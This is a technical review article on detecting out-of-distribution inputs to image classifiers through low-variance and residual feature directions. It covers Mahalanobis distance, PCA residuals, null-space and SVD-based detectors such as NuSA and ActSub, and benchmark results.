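# Detecting out-of-distribution inputs from the low-variance directions of a network's features

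## Features, variance and the task of spotting unfamiliar inputs

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of deciding whether an input to a trained model comes from the same distribution as the model's training data. Inputs that do are called in-distribution (ID). For example, an animal photo classifier will eventually receive a photo of a car or a grey frame from a broken camera, and it should not label either one a dog. Most of the research concerns image classifiers.

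A network turns each image into a long vector of numbers. Across familiar images, these vectors vary a great deal in a few directions and hardly at all in the others. Unfamiliar images often produce unusual values in the low-variance directions, and one family of detectors uses this to spot them. The best-known of these detectors is virtual-logit matching, which Wang, Li and colleagues (2022) introduced in *ViM*.

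### Why a classifier can be confident and wrong

A classifier with C classes outputs C numbers called logits, one for each class. The softmax function turns them into probabilities that add up to one by exponentiating each logit and dividing by the sum of all the exponentials. No probability is assigned to "none of these". *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a classifier that knows only cats and dogs and receives an airplane. If the airplane shares a feature that separates cats from dogs, the classifier may label it with high confidence, though it looks like neither. Training rewards the classifier only for telling the known classes apart, not for distinguishing them from everything else.

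In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, which assigned an average probability of 91% to the digit it predicted. They attribute this high confidence to the exponential in the softmax, which grows so fast that a small lead in one logit becomes a large lead in probability.

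Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) prove in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that multiplying almost any input by a larger and larger factor drives a ReLU network's probability for the leading class toward one. ReLU networks are a common type whose units pass positive numbers on unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. They divide the input space into finitely many regions, within each of which every logit is a linear function of the input plus a constant. As the input is scaled up, it eventually stays in a single region, where each logit changes at its own constant rate, so the gaps between the logits grow without limit. The proof assumes that no two classes have the same linear part in a region.

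Pixel values are bounded, however, so the theorem does not apply directly to images, and the effect on real images is milder. Hein and colleagues' classifier for CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, gave its top class an average probability of 0.949 on CIFAR-10 test images and 0.80 on photographs of house numbers. Confidence therefore carries some information about unfamiliarity, but 0.80 is far too high for images that belong to none of the ten classes.

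A detector adds a score and a threshold to the classifier. The score should be higher for unfamiliar inputs. To set the threshold, one scores ID images held back from training and picks the value that 95% of their scores fall below. The detector then rejects any input that scores above it. Some papers score familiarity and reject low values instead, which is equivalent to changing the sign of the score. Setting the threshold this way requires no OOD examples, which matters because nobody has a representative sample of everything that might turn up. A detector that works on a finished network without retraining it is called post-hoc.

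### From image to logits

An image classifier has two parts. The backbone, by far the larger, turns the image into a vector x of N numbers, the feature. The head is a single linear layer that turns the feature into logits:

l = Wᵀx + b

The matrix W has N rows and C columns, and b holds one constant per class. Each logit is therefore the inner product of the feature with one column of W, plus a constant. The logit for "dog", for example, measures how far the feature extends in the direction of the "dog" column. When N is larger than C, some directions in feature space don't change any logit, and these make up the null space of the head. Two images can thus have identical logits but quite different features, and a detector that uses only logits cannot distinguish them.

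A backbone can also be trained on unlabelled data. Self-supervised training gives the network a task made from the data itself, such as filling in a hidden part of an image or producing similar features for two crops of the same photograph. The resulting backbone has no classes, and it has no head until someone adds one.

### Variance and the residual

A two-dimensional example shows what "low-variance direction" means. Suppose a network's features consist of two numbers, and the features of many ID images are plotted as points centered on the origin. If the two numbers tend to rise and fall together, the points form an ellipse elongated along the rising diagonal. The covariance matrix contains the variance of each number and the covariance between them, which measures how they vary together. Suppose both variances are 5 and the covariance is 4. The eigenvectors of the matrix point along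 the axes of the ellipse, and each eigenvalue is the variance of the data along that axis. Here the eigenvalues are 9 for the rising diagonal and 1 for the falling diagonal, which is the low-variance direction. The corresponding standard deviations are 3 and 1.

Two new points, (3, 3) and (3, −3), both lie 4.24 from the origin. Each coordinate, taken alone, is unremarkable, at about 1.3 standard deviations. But (3, 3) lies only 1.4 standard deviations out along the long axis, while (3, −3) lies 4.2 standard deviations out along the short one. The second point breaks the pattern of the data, and it does so along the low-variance direction. Whitening the data, which here means dividing the long axis by 3 and the short one by 1, would make the cloud round, so that ordinary distance from the centre reflected how unusual a point is.

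Principal component analysis (PCA) does the same with hundreds or thousands of dimensions. It computes the eigenvectors of the covariance matrix and keeps the D with the largest eigenvalues, which span the principal subspace. Every feature then splits into a part inside the subspace and a residual at right angles to it. With D = 1 in the example, the principal subspace is the rising diagonal. The residual of (3, 3) is zero, and the residual of (3, −3) is the whole vector.

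The residual of a feature is unrelated to the "residual" in residual networks, or ResNets, a common image architecture that many of the classifiers in this literature use. ResNets are named for their skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output. The residual of a feature is defined the same way in a ResNet as in any other network.

### Kinds of unfamiliarity

Suppose a classifier is trained on CIFAR-10, whose ten classes include airplanes, birds, dogs and trucks. A photograph of an apple is near-OOD because it belongs to a new class but still shows a single object in an ordinary picture. A handwritten digit is far-OOD because both its meaning and its look differ from anything in the training set. A blurry photograph of a dog is an example of covariate shift, where a known class appears under changed conditions. Outside the benchmarks, the change is often a different machine or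 hospital, an example given by Li and colleagues.

By the usual convention, the blurry dog still counts as ID, so a detector that rejects it has made a mistake. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *OpenOOD v1.5*, a large benchmark of detectors, argue that a classifier should still recognise it as a dog, and *COOkeD* (2025) follows the same rule. The convention suits a photo library better than a clinic, where staff may want an alarm about a new scanner.

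The border between near-OOD and far-OOD data is less settled. The first version of the benchmark, *OpenOOD* (2022), drew it by appearance. Near-OOD data contain only new classes, while far-OOD data also look obviously different. For ImageNet-1K, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, Zhang and colleagues found the distinction hard to draw by meaning because the classes already cover so much, so they sorted the test sets by how difficult they were for detectors. On ImageNet, detectors therefore do worse on near-OOD data partly because the test sets were sorted by difficulty.

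### Measuring a detector

Two metrics recur. The first, AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), is the chance that a random OOD image scores above a random ID image. Suppose a detector gives twenty ID images the scores 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 20, and five OOD images the scores 15.5, 18.5, 25, 30 and 40. There are 100 pairs of one OOD and one ID image. The three highest OOD images score above all 20 ID images, and the other two score above 15 and 18 of them, so the AUROC is 93%. Random scores would give 50% on average.

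FPR95 is the share of OOD images that the detector accepts when the threshold lets 95% of ID images through. A threshold just above 19 lets through nineteen of the twenty ID images and two of the five OOD images, so FPR95 is 40%. The detector looks good on AUROC but poor on FPR95 because AUROC covers every possible threshold, whereas FPR95 depends on a single one, set by the most unusual ID images.

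FPR95 values from different papers may not be comparable, because papers differ in which class they count as positive. Wang and colleagues count ID images as positive, as does most work on these detectors, but Zhang and colleagues count OOD images as positive. AUROC is the same either way. With OOD images as the positive class, FPR95 is the share of ID images rejected when the detector catches 95% of OOD images, which in the example is 25% instead of 40%.

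### The scores and test sets that recur

New detectors have to beat a handful of older ones. The simplest is Hendrycks and Gimpel's baseline, which uses the maximum softmax probability, the probability of the top class, and treats a low value as a sign of an OOD input. *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (Liu, Owens and colleagues, 2020) replaces this probability with the energy score, E = −log Σᵢ exp(lᵢ). Softmax probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, while the energy also depends on their overall level. In one of the paper's examples, a CIFAR-10 image and a house number receive nearly the same softmax confidence, 1.0 and 0.99, but energies of −11.19 and −7.11.

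Other scores use the feature itself. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022) scale every feature to length one and measure the distance from a new feature to its k-th nearest neighbour among the training features, with k = 50 for CIFAR-10. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018) proposed the class-conditional Mahalanobis distance in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*. They compute the mean feature of each class and one covariance matrix shared by all classes. The score is the distance to the closest mean, with each squared component divided by the ID variance in its direction.

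The ranking of these scores depends heavily on the test data, so a result on a single test set is weak evidence of how a detector performs in general. For one ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, Sun and colleagues report that the Mahalanobis distance has an FPR95 of 9% on house numbers and 84% on photographs of places, while their own nearest-neighbour score has 28% and 48%.

Small-scale experiments use CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, as the ID data. Each can serve as near-OOD data for the other, and images of digits, house numbers, textures and scenes serve as far-OOD data. These benchmarks take little compute, but their images are only 32 by 32 pixels. Larger experiments use ImageNet-1K as the ID data and take the OOD images from separate collections. Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023), in *In or Out?*, checked 400 random images from each of the existing collections and counted those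 that actually contained an object from an ImageNet-1K class.

| Test set | Contents | What it tests | Images with a known object |
|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist | 10,000 photographs of 110 plant species | Fine distinctions between natural kinds | 2.5% |
| Textures | 5,640 images showing 47 kinds of pattern | Surfaces and patterns rather than whole objects | 25.6% |
| OpenImage-O | 17,632 photographs, filtered by hand from a general collection | A broad mix of everyday content | 4.9% |
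| ImageNet-O | 2,000 images chosen because a classifier was confident about them | Deliberately hard cases | 20.2% |
| NINCO | 5,879 images in 64 classes | Hard new classes without contamination | None, by design |

Bitterwolf and colleagues built NINCO as a remedy and checked every image in it themselves. They also supply 17 sets of synthetic images, such as plain black or grey frames, which any detector should reject.

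The last column matters most for Textures. Wang and colleagues removed four of its categories because they overlap with ImageNet classes, yet Bitterwolf and colleagues still found objects from ImageNet classes in 20% of the remaining images. A detector that correctly accepted those images could not have an FPR95 much below 20%. A far lower FPR95 means that the detector also rejects many images of known classes, perhaps because it responds more to the look of a close-up pattern than to the absence of a known class.

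## What low-variance directions reveal about unfamiliar inputs

The Mahalanobis distance shows most directly why low-variance directions matter, because it splits into one term for each eigenvector of the covariance matrix. Write μ for the mean of the ID features, Σ for their covariance matrix, and uᵢ and λᵢ for its eigenvectors and eigenvalues, with the largest eigenvalue first. The squared distance of a feature x from the mean is (x − μ)ᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ). The inverse matrix Σ⁻¹ has the same eigenvectors as Σ, but its eigenvalues are 1/λᵢ. If yᵢ = uᵢᵀ(x − μ) stands for how far x lies from the mean along uᵢ, then

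Δ² = y₁²/λ₁ + y₂²/λ₂ + … + y_N²/λ_N

Suppose a feature lies 2 units from the mean along a direction in which the ID variance is 100. That shift adds 4/100 = 0.04 to the squared Mahalanobis distance. The same shift along a direction with a variance of 0.04 adds 4/0.04 = 100. Both shifts add 4 to the squared Euclidean distance. The feature is 0.2 standard deviations from the mean in the first case and 10 in the second.

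The low-variance directions also dominate the score partly because there are so many of them. Over the ID data, yᵢ² averages λᵢ, so each term in the squared distance averages one, whatever its direction's variance. A feature of 512 numbers therefore has an average squared distance of 512, and the nine directions of largest variance contribute only nine of that. If the features were Gaussian, the total would vary from image to image with a standard deviation of 32. Tripling those nine terms from their average would add 18 to the total, which is less than one standard deviation.

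### An idea from quality control

Statisticians were looking for outliers in the last few principal components by the 1970s. An outlier in the first few components usually has an extreme value in at least one of the original measurements, so a plot of that measurement is enough to find it. An outlier in the last few components breaks a correlation between measurements. For example, short people are common and so are people with long forearms, but a short person with long forearms is unusual. Jackson and Mudholkar (1979) proposed tests for PCA residuals and suggested using them to detect outliers in quality control.

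Nomikos and MacGregor (1995), in *Multivariate SPC Charts for Monitoring Batch Processes*, applied the idea to 55 batches from an industrial polymer reactor. For each batch they had ten variables (temperatures, pressures and flow rates) measured at 100 points in time, or 1,000 numbers. They kept two principal components. Six batches lay far from the rest inside the principal subspace. Batch 49 looked ordinary there but had a very large residual. It had deviated during a part of the run when most measurements normally stay flat, and the two components gave that part almost no weight.

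Nomikos and MacGregor attribute the difference to the kind of fault. A batch that varies in the usual ways, but by too much, moves far out within the principal subspace. A fault unlike anything in the reference data moves the batch out of that subspace and enlarges its residual. Four other batches had poor or borderline quality but looked normal in both respects, because whatever went wrong did not show up in the ten measurements. A detector that works on a network's features likewise cannot recover a difference that the backbone fails to encode.

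In *Feature Extraction for One-Class Classification*, Tax and Müller (2003) found that low-variance directions were the most informative when the training data contain only one class and the task is to detect inputs from outside that class. In ordinary classification, people often use PCA to discard these directions, hoping that the remaining ones separate the classes. Tax and Müller argued that this is often a mistake in the one-class setting.

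### Directions that classify and directions that detect

Lee and colleagues had justified their Mahalanobis score as a form of classification confidence. Their starting point is a model in which the features of each class follow a Gaussian distribution, with a separate mean μ_c for each class and a single covariance matrix for all of them. Bayes' rule then gives the class probabilities as a softmax over

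μ_cᵀΣ⁻¹x − ½μ_cᵀΣ⁻¹μ_c + log β_c

where β_c is the frequency of class c. This is linear in x, just like the logits of a network, with Σ⁻¹μ_c as the weights for class c. Lee and colleagues therefore supposed that the features of a trained classifier might follow such distributions, and used the distance to the nearest class mean as a confidence score.

The algebra also shows that an input can lie far from every class mean and still receive ordinary-looking class probabilities. The squared distance to each class mean contains the term xᵀΣ⁻¹x, which adds to the distance but doesn't affect the probabilities, because it is the same for every class and cancels in the softmax.

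Kamoi and Kobayashi (2020), in *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?*, doubted the Mahalanobis score's assumption that all classes share one covariance matrix. The classification head takes inner products of the features with its weights, so the features of each class tend to spread outward from the origin in that class's own direction, and one covariance matrix cannot describe them all. A digit classifier with two-dimensional features showed this poor fit. The score still worked very well on real networks with hundreds of feature dimensions, so Kamoi and Kobayashi suspected that it relied on directions that classification hardly uses.

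One experiment used a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, with 512-dimensional features and house numbers as the OOD data. Almost all the information about the class was in the first nine principal components. A linear classifier reached 94.1% accuracy on all 512 components and the same accuracy on the first nine alone. On components 10 to 512, its accuracy was 20.5%, where guessing would give 10%.

To find out which components contain information about unfamiliarity, Kamoi and Kobayashi defined a partial Mahalanobis distance, which sums yᵢ²/λᵢ over only a chosen set of components. They also defined a marginal Mahalanobis distance, which needs no class labels because it uses the mean of all the training features and the covariance around that mean.

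| Score | Components used | AUROC on house numbers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Class-conditional Mahalanobis | All 512 | 93.92 |
| Class-conditional Mahalanobis | 10 to 512 | 94.05 |
| Class-conditional Mahalanobis | 1 to 9 | 88.09 |
| Marginal Mahalanobis | All 512 | 93.92 |
| Marginal Mahalanobis | 10 to 512 | 93.94 |
| Euclidean distance from the mean | All 512 | 89.33 |

Dropping the first nine components does not lower the AUROC, which is not very surprising, since nine terms out of 512 can hardly change the total unless they are very large. It is more informative to compare the two groups directly. The 503 low-variance components reach an AUROC of 94.05%, against 88.09% for the top nine. This favours the low-variance components, but there are far more of them, and the top nine still carry a good deal of signal.

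The class-conditional rows also use different eigenvectors from the accuracy test. For the class-conditional distance, Kamoi and Kobayashi subtracted the nearest class mean from each feature before computing the components, so the first nine are the directions in which images vary most within a class. They left the class means in for both the accuracy test and the marginal distance, so the fairest comparison is between those two on components 10 to 512. With these 503 directions, the classifier is nearly useless, but the marginal distance reaches an AUROC of 93.94%.

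Kamoi and Kobayashi say that their nine components hold about 70% of the variance. They call the number arbitrary, but it is a natural cutoff for ten classes, because the class means span at most nine dimensions after the overall mean is subtracted. Neural collapse, the tendency of features to gather tightly at their class means late in training, would leave little variance in other directions.

These results are evidence against the explanation by classification confidence. If the score measured how well an input fits its predicted class, detection should get worse without the class labels, or without the directions that tell the classes apart. Neither change made it worse on this test. The experiment shows where the signal is, but not why house numbers produce large values in directions that the classifier barely uses. It also covers only one network and one OOD dataset, and house numbers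 look nothing like most CIFAR-10 images.

Kamoi and Kobayashi compared the class-conditional and marginal distances on 18 combinations of network, training set and OOD set. They used Lee and colleagues' full method, which combines scores from several layers and slightly alters each image before scoring it. The two AUROCs never differed by more than 0.8 percentage points, but they had tuned each detector on images from the same OOD set that they tested it on. When they tuned on one OOD set and tested on another, the gap grew, sometimes in favor of one distance and sometimes the other. For a ResNet trained on CIFAR-100, a detector tuned on house numbers had an AUROC on scene photographs of 43.4% with class means and 76.7% without. For a DenseNet, another common image architecture, trained on CIFAR-10, the corresponding figures were 98.4% and 93.0%. Class information can therefore matter, and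 the near-equality is partly due to the tuning.

If the Mahalanobis distance and the softmax use different information, combining them should work better than using either alone. Kamoi and Kobayashi combined the marginal distance with ODIN, which refines the softmax score by dividing the logits by a constant and slightly altering the image. They tuned the detectors on images of house numbers and tested them on small photographs from other classes. For a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-100, ODIN had an AUROC of 68.2%, the marginal distance 74.1% and the combination 86.3%. For the corresponding ResNet, the combination had a lower AUROC (70.0%) than the marginal distance alone (85.1%). Combining the scores helped in most cases, but the weights given to the two scores must also suit OOD data that wasn't used for tuning.

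The low-variance signal does not appear in every network. Kamoi and Kobayashi examined metric-learning networks, which learn to classify by comparing distances between features and are popular when each class has only a few examples. They trained on characters from many alphabets and used a separate collection of handwritten letters as OOD data. For an ordinary classifier, the marginal Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 80.7% and the Euclidean distance 47.5%. For metric-learning models called prototypical networks, the Euclidean distance was better, at 84.7% against 80.3%. In a test with bird species as the ID data and general photographs as the OOD data, the Mahalanobis distance was better than the Euclidean distance on every model, but on an ordinary ResNet classifier it reached only 51.6%, barely better than guessing. These tests were unusually hard because the ID images came from classes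 that the networks had not seen in training, but the results still give no reason to expect the signal in an arbitrary network.

### Defects that the network never learned to look for

*Modeling the Distribution of Normal Data in Pre-Trained Deep Features* (Rippel, Mertens and Merhof, 2020) reports a similar pattern in industrial inspection. The data came from MVTec AD, which contains photographs of ten kinds of object and five kinds of texture, such as screws, hazelnuts and carpets. The training images show only flawless items, and the task is to pick out test images with defects such as scratches, dents and stains.

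The method uses EfficientNet-B4, an image classifier trained on ImageNet, without changing its weights. For each kind of item, it runs the flawless images through the network, reads out the features at nine levels of depth, and computes a mean and covariance matrix at each level. The anomaly score is a new image's Mahalanobis distance from that mean.

At the seventh level, the Euclidean distance had an average AUROC of 82.9%. Dividing each of the 272 features by its standard deviation raised this only to 85.1%. The Mahalanobis distance, which also accounts for correlations between the features, reached 96.7%. Many defects therefore resembled the point (3, −3) from the earlier example, whose coordinates are unremarkable individually but don't fit the pattern that links them.

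Rippel and colleagues then did one set of runs with only the high-variance components that together account for 99% or 95% of the variance in flawless images. They did another set with only the low-variance components that account for the last 1%, 0.1% or 0.01%.

| Components kept | AUROC at level 7 (%) | AUROC with all nine levels added up (%) |
|---|---|---|
| All | 96.7 | 94.8 |
| High-variance, 99% of the variance | 93.4 | 89.6 |
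| High-variance, 95% of the variance | 87.1 | 82.2 |
| Low-variance, 1% of the variance | 96.1 | 95.6 |
| Low-variance, 0.1% of the variance | 94.5 | 95.5 |
| Low-variance, 0.01% of the variance | 89.6 | 94.0 |

At level 7, removing the components with 99% of the variance lowered the AUROC by 0.6 percentage points, while removing those with the remaining 1% lowered it by 3.3. With all levels summed, removing the high-variance components slightly improved the detector. However, the last 1% of the variance may be spread over a large part of the 272 directions. The most extreme setting is easier to interpret because it kept few components. At level 7, an average of 15.6 components held the last 0.01% of the variance, and they alone gave an AUROC of 89.6%.

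Unusual inputs stood out along low-variance directions both here and in the CIFAR-10 experiment, but the two results may have different causes. The CIFAR-10 network was trained on the same images that defined its low-variance directions, and those directions had little use in its task. EfficientNet-B4 was trained on ImageNet, so a direction that barely varies among pictures of flawless hazelnuts may vary widely among ImageNet photographs and help distinguish their classes.

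Rippel and colleagues use the result to explain why detectors trained from scratch on flawless images often do poorly. The features that reveal defects hardly vary in flawless images, so they are difficult to learn from those images alone. A network trained on ImageNet has already learned many of them. Their autoencoder, a network that learns to compress and reconstruct flawless images, had an AUROC of at most 81.8%, against 95.2% for the Mahalanobis distance on all the pretrained features. This gap fits the explanation but does not isolate the effect of the features, because good features also need a suitable score. A one-class support vector machine, an older method that draws a boundary around the normal data, had an AUROC of only 78.1% on the same pretrained features.

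The variances of low-variance directions are hard to estimate in practice. With few training images, the smallest estimated eigenvalues tend to be too small, and dividing by them inflates the scores of new ID images. When there are more dimensions than images, some estimated eigenvalues are exactly zero, so the estimated covariance matrix has no inverse. Rippel and colleagues dealt with this by shrinkage, which mixes the estimated covariance matrix with a multiple of the identity matrix and so raises the smallest eigenvalues above zero.

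Shrinkage did not solve the problem entirely. A threshold set from Gaussian theory should have rejected 0.3% of flawless items, but with a smaller network, EfficientNet-B0, it rejected 13.5%. Using only the high-variance components lowered the figure to 5.8%, and using only the low-variance ones raised it to 18.9%. For EfficientNet-B4, which separated defects better, the figure was 44.7%. A detector can therefore rank defective items above flawless ones very well and still raise far too many false alarms at a threshold chosen by theory. Setting the threshold on held-back ID images avoids the Gaussian assumption but requires enough images to set some aside.

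There is also no reliable rule for how many components to keep. In *Heuristic Hyperparameter Choice for Image Anomaly Detection*, Jiang, Bertoldo and Decencière (2023) tried every possible number of low-variance components for each kind of item and each level of EfficientNet-B4. The best number varied, and was sometimes fewer than all of them. They then tested several rules for predicting this number from flawless images. One rule, which makes the cut where the ratio between neighbouring eigenvalues is largest, worked well for tiles and zippers but kept too many components for carpets and grids. A rule based on artificial defects looked more promising, but they found none that worked in every case.

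Rippel and colleagues removed components only from the two EfficientNets. They kept all components when scoring ResNets, the best of which reached an AUROC of 90.4%. The evidence from 2020 therefore comes from a few convolutional networks, mostly trained on very small images. Later spectral analyses, including *MaRS* (2026) and *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection* (2025), find the same pattern in newer models, although the number of directions needed for good detection varies widely between models.

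## Which subspace counts as residual

A residual is what remains of a feature after certain directions are removed, so it depends on which ones. Detectors differ in the directions they remove, but papers often use the same word for all the results. Kamoi and Kobayashi used two versions in one experiment, one based on variance around the overall mean and the other on variance around the class means. The two had almost the same AUROC on images of house numbers, but they can disagree completely on other data.

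Four constructions cover most of the detectors:

- The null space of the head consists of the directions z that change no logit, which means that Wᵀz = 0.
- The PCA residual lies outside the D directions in which ID features vary most around their overall mean μ. If the columns of U are these directions and I is the identity matrix, the residual of x is (I − UUᵀ)(x − μ).
- The within-class residual follows the same recipe, but with variance around the class means. It lies outside the directions in which images of the same class differ most from one another.
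- The discriminant residual is what remains after one removes the directions that best separate the classes. A simpler variant removes only the weight vector of the predicted class.

Computing the null space requires only the head's weights. The PCA residual requires ID features but no labels, and the within-class and discriminant residuals require both.

### An example in three dimensions

Suppose features have three coordinates, along the axes e₁, e₂ and e₃, and a classifier has two classes whose weight vectors, (1, 0, 0) and (−1, 0, 0), both lie along e₁. The ID variances along the three axes are 9, 4 and 0.01. Nearly all the variance along e₁ comes from the difference between the class means, which are about 3 to either side of zero, and the variance within each class is only 0.04. The classes do not differ along e₂ or e₃.

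The logits do not depend on e₂ or e₃, so these two axes span the null space. PCA with D = 2 keeps e₁ and e₂, which have the largest variances, and leaves only e₃ as the residual. The two residual subspaces therefore differ in whether they include e₂, which has no effect on the logits but varies a lot among familiar images.

Within a class, e₂ has by far the largest variance, so a within-class analysis that keeps one component keeps e₂ and leaves e₁ and e₃ as the residual. The discriminant residual, like the null space, consists of e₂ and e₃. However, the main detector based on the discriminant residual first whitens the features by their within-class variance, which here means dividing the e₂ coordinate by 2 and the e₃ coordinate by 0.1.

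The table gives the length of each residual for three unfamiliar features, with the root-mean-square length over ID features for comparison. The within-class residual is measured from the nearest class mean.

| Residual | Typical ID length | (3, 6, 0) | (3, 0, 0.5) | (0, 0, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Null space of the head | 2.0 | 6 | 0.5 | 0 |
| PCA, D = 2 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Within-class, one component kept | 0.2 | 0 | 0.5 | 3 |
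| Discriminant, whitened | 1.4 | 3 | 5 | 0 |

The feature (3, 6, 0) is three standard deviations out along e₂. Its null-space residual is three times the typical length, but its PCA residual is zero. The feature (3, 0, 0.5) is five standard deviations out along e₃, and its PCA residual is five times the typical length. The null space also contains e₃, but familiar images vary so much along e₂ that a null-space residual of length 0.5 is unremarkable. Whitening solves this problem, so the discriminant residual is unusually long for both features.

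The feature (0, 0, 0) lies halfway between the two classes, where hardly any ID image falls. It is also the average of all ID features, so its PCA residual is zero. Only its within-class residual is long. We could also detect this feature from its logits, which are equal and would give each class a probability of 50%, but we cannot detect the other two this way because their logits are the same as those of a typical image from one of the classes.

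### Detectors built from the head's weights

Cook, Zare and Gader (2020), in *Outlier Detection through Null Space Analysis of Neural Networks*, proposed a detector called NuSA. They illustrate the problem with a photograph to which they added noise from a network's null space. A person would notice the noise, but the network's output stays the same. Their score is

NuSA(x) = ‖Px‖ / ‖x‖, with P = W(WᵀW)⁻¹Wᵀ

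The matrix P projects a feature onto the span of the class weights. The score is 1 for a feature with no null-space part and falls towards 0 as that part grows. In the three-dimensional example, where the weights span only e₁, an ID feature such as (3, 2, 0.1) scores 0.83 and the unfamiliar feature (3, 6, 0) scores 0.45.

Cook and colleagues add the NuSA score, summed over the network's fully connected layers, to the training loss, so NuSA is not a post-hoc detector. Training then controls how much of each feature lies in the null space. Their paper is inconsistent as printed. The loss pushes training features into the null space, but the rule for new inputs rejects those with low scores, whose features lie mostly in the null space.

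To test NuSA, they trained small networks on features from a WideResNet, treating some CIFAR-10 classes as known and the rest as outliers. With five known classes, NuSA beat several standard outlier detectors on average across all 252 ways to choose the classes, but lost to three others, one of which uses nearest neighbours. Classification accuracy hardly changed. The test was easier than a real one because the WideResNet had already learned all ten classes, including those used as outliers.

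A head may also have no null space if it has no more features than classes. When there are more features than classes, the null space has at least N − C dimensions. A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet-1K has 2,048 features and 1,000 classes, so its null space has at least 1,048 dimensions. But ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, has only 768 features. If its 1,000 weight vectors span all 768 dimensions, Wᵀz = 0 only when z = 0. Every nonzero shift then changes at least one logit, and projecting a feature vector onto the span of the weights leaves it unchanged, so the ratio in NuSA would be 1 for every input.

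The same backbone with a ten-class head would have a null space of at least 758 dimensions. The size of the null space thus depends partly on the number of labeled classes, and not on how the features vary. The PCA residual of the 768-dimensional features exists for any D below 768, whatever the number of classes.

### Directions that hardly matter to the head

Even a full-rank head responds much more strongly to some feature directions than to others. Zöngür, Hesse and Roth (2025), in *Activation Subspaces for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, use this difference to define a residual that does not require a null space. They apply singular value decomposition (SVD) to the head's weight matrix, which gives perpendicular feature directions v₁, v₂ and so on. Each direction has a singular value, which is how far the logit vector moves when the feature vector moves one unit along that direction.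 Directions in the null space have a singular value of zero.

The detector ActSub splits each feature into a decisive part, along the k directions with the largest singular values, and an insignificant part, along all the others. It sets k so that the two parts have the same average length over the training images. The insignificant part therefore makes up a large share of the feature, and "insignificant" refers only to its effect on the logits.

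ActSub scores the insignificant part by computing its cosine similarity to the insignificant parts of a random tenth of the training images and averaging the highest values. For the decisive part, it uses SCALE, an earlier method that multiplies a feature by a factor computed from its own activations before the head turns it into logits, and then computes the energy. ActSub multiplies the two scores, with an exponent that sets the weight of the cosine term. The method uses some OOD examples, because Zöngür and colleagues tune this exponent on validation data that include them.

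To find where the useful information lies, they applied the same cosine score to each part of an ImageNet ResNet-50's features. The near-OOD datasets were NINCO and SSB-Hard, which both contain classes similar to those in ImageNet. The far-OOD datasets were iNaturalist, Textures and OpenImage-O.

| Part of the feature | Near-OOD AUROC (%) | Far-OOD AUROC (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Decisive | 70.2 | 76.3 |
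| Whole feature | 71.8 | 87.8 |
| Insignificant | 67.5 | 92.7 |

The insignificant part is the best of the three for far-OOD data and the worst for near-OOD data. This makes sense if a new class that resembles the known ones differs from them mainly in the properties the classifier uses, while a close-up of a texture differs in many others. With SCALE and the energy score instead of cosine similarity, the decisive part reached 84.9% on near-OOD data and 93.6% on far-OOD data. The full detector reached 84.2% and 97.0%, so the insignificant part helped only with far-OOD data. SCALE on the whole feature reached 81.4% and 96.5%.

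### The direction that raises every logit

Adding the same number to every logit leaves the class probabilities unchanged. Suppose two classes have the weights (1, 1) and (−1, 1). A step along the second axis raises both logits equally, so it doesn't affect the probabilities even though it isn't in the null space. Such a step, which Zöngür and colleagues call softmax-invariant, does change the energy score.

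In their ResNet-50, this direction lines up almost perfectly with the singular vector for the head's smallest nonzero singular value. They attribute this to training with the softmax, and the gradients support that explanation. For a training image with feature x, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the weights of class c is (p_c − y_c)x, where p_c is the predicted probability and y_c is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. These gradients add up to zero over the classes, so plain gradient descent does not change the sum of the class weights, and weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, shrinks it. If the sum is small, even a long step in feature space can raise all the logits together only slightly.

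However, the same direction overlaps strongly with several high-variance principal components of the ID features, most of all with the first. Like e₂ in the three-dimensional example, it hardly matters for classification, but familiar images vary a lot along it. A PCA residual therefore leaves out much of this direction, whereas ActSub's insignificant part includes it.

Zöngür and colleagues measured how the choice of subspace affects ActSub by building it on four of them. One version used PCA with D = 512, which covers 95% of the variance. Another, softmax-invariant PCA, first set the variance along the softmax-invariant direction to zero, which forces that direction into the residual. The other two used the null space and the SVD.

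| How the residual is defined | Residual alone, near-OOD AUROC (%) | Residual alone, far-OOD AUROC (%) | Full detector, near-OOD AUROC (%) | Full detector, far-OOD AUROC (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCA | 64.1 | 71.6 | 80.4 | 96.2 |
| Softmax-invariant PCA | 65.7 | 90.6 | 80.7 | 96.7 |
| Null space | 66.4 | 92.2 | 80.0 | 96.8 |
| SVD | 67.5 | 92.7 | 84.2 | 97.0 |

On far-OOD data, the SVD residual beats the PCA residual by 21 percentage points, and 19 of those come from moving a single direction. The other 1,536 directions of the PCA residual may work quite well for detection. The comparison also uses only cosine similarity, whereas most PCA detectors use the length of the residual. On the same far-OOD data, ViM, which combines the length of a PCA residual with the logits, had an AUROC of 92.7%, against 89.5% for the energy score alone. The ablation shows that a PCA residual and a null-space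 residual contain different information, but it doesn't show that PCA is worse for every score.

In the full detector, the choice of residual matters much less for far-OOD data. The SVD's main advantage in this detector is on near-OOD data, and it comes from a cleaner decisive part, not from the residual.

The insignificant part was much less useful in MobileNetV2, a small convolutional network. By itself it had an average AUROC of 76.2% over four OOD datasets, compared with 89.9% in the ResNet-50, and it did well only on Textures. On a ViT-B/16, the best version of ActSub reached 78.5% on near-OOD data and 91.6% on far-OOD data, compared with 77.0% and 92.8% for ViM. The SVD makes the method possible without a null space, but it doesn't guarantee an improvement.

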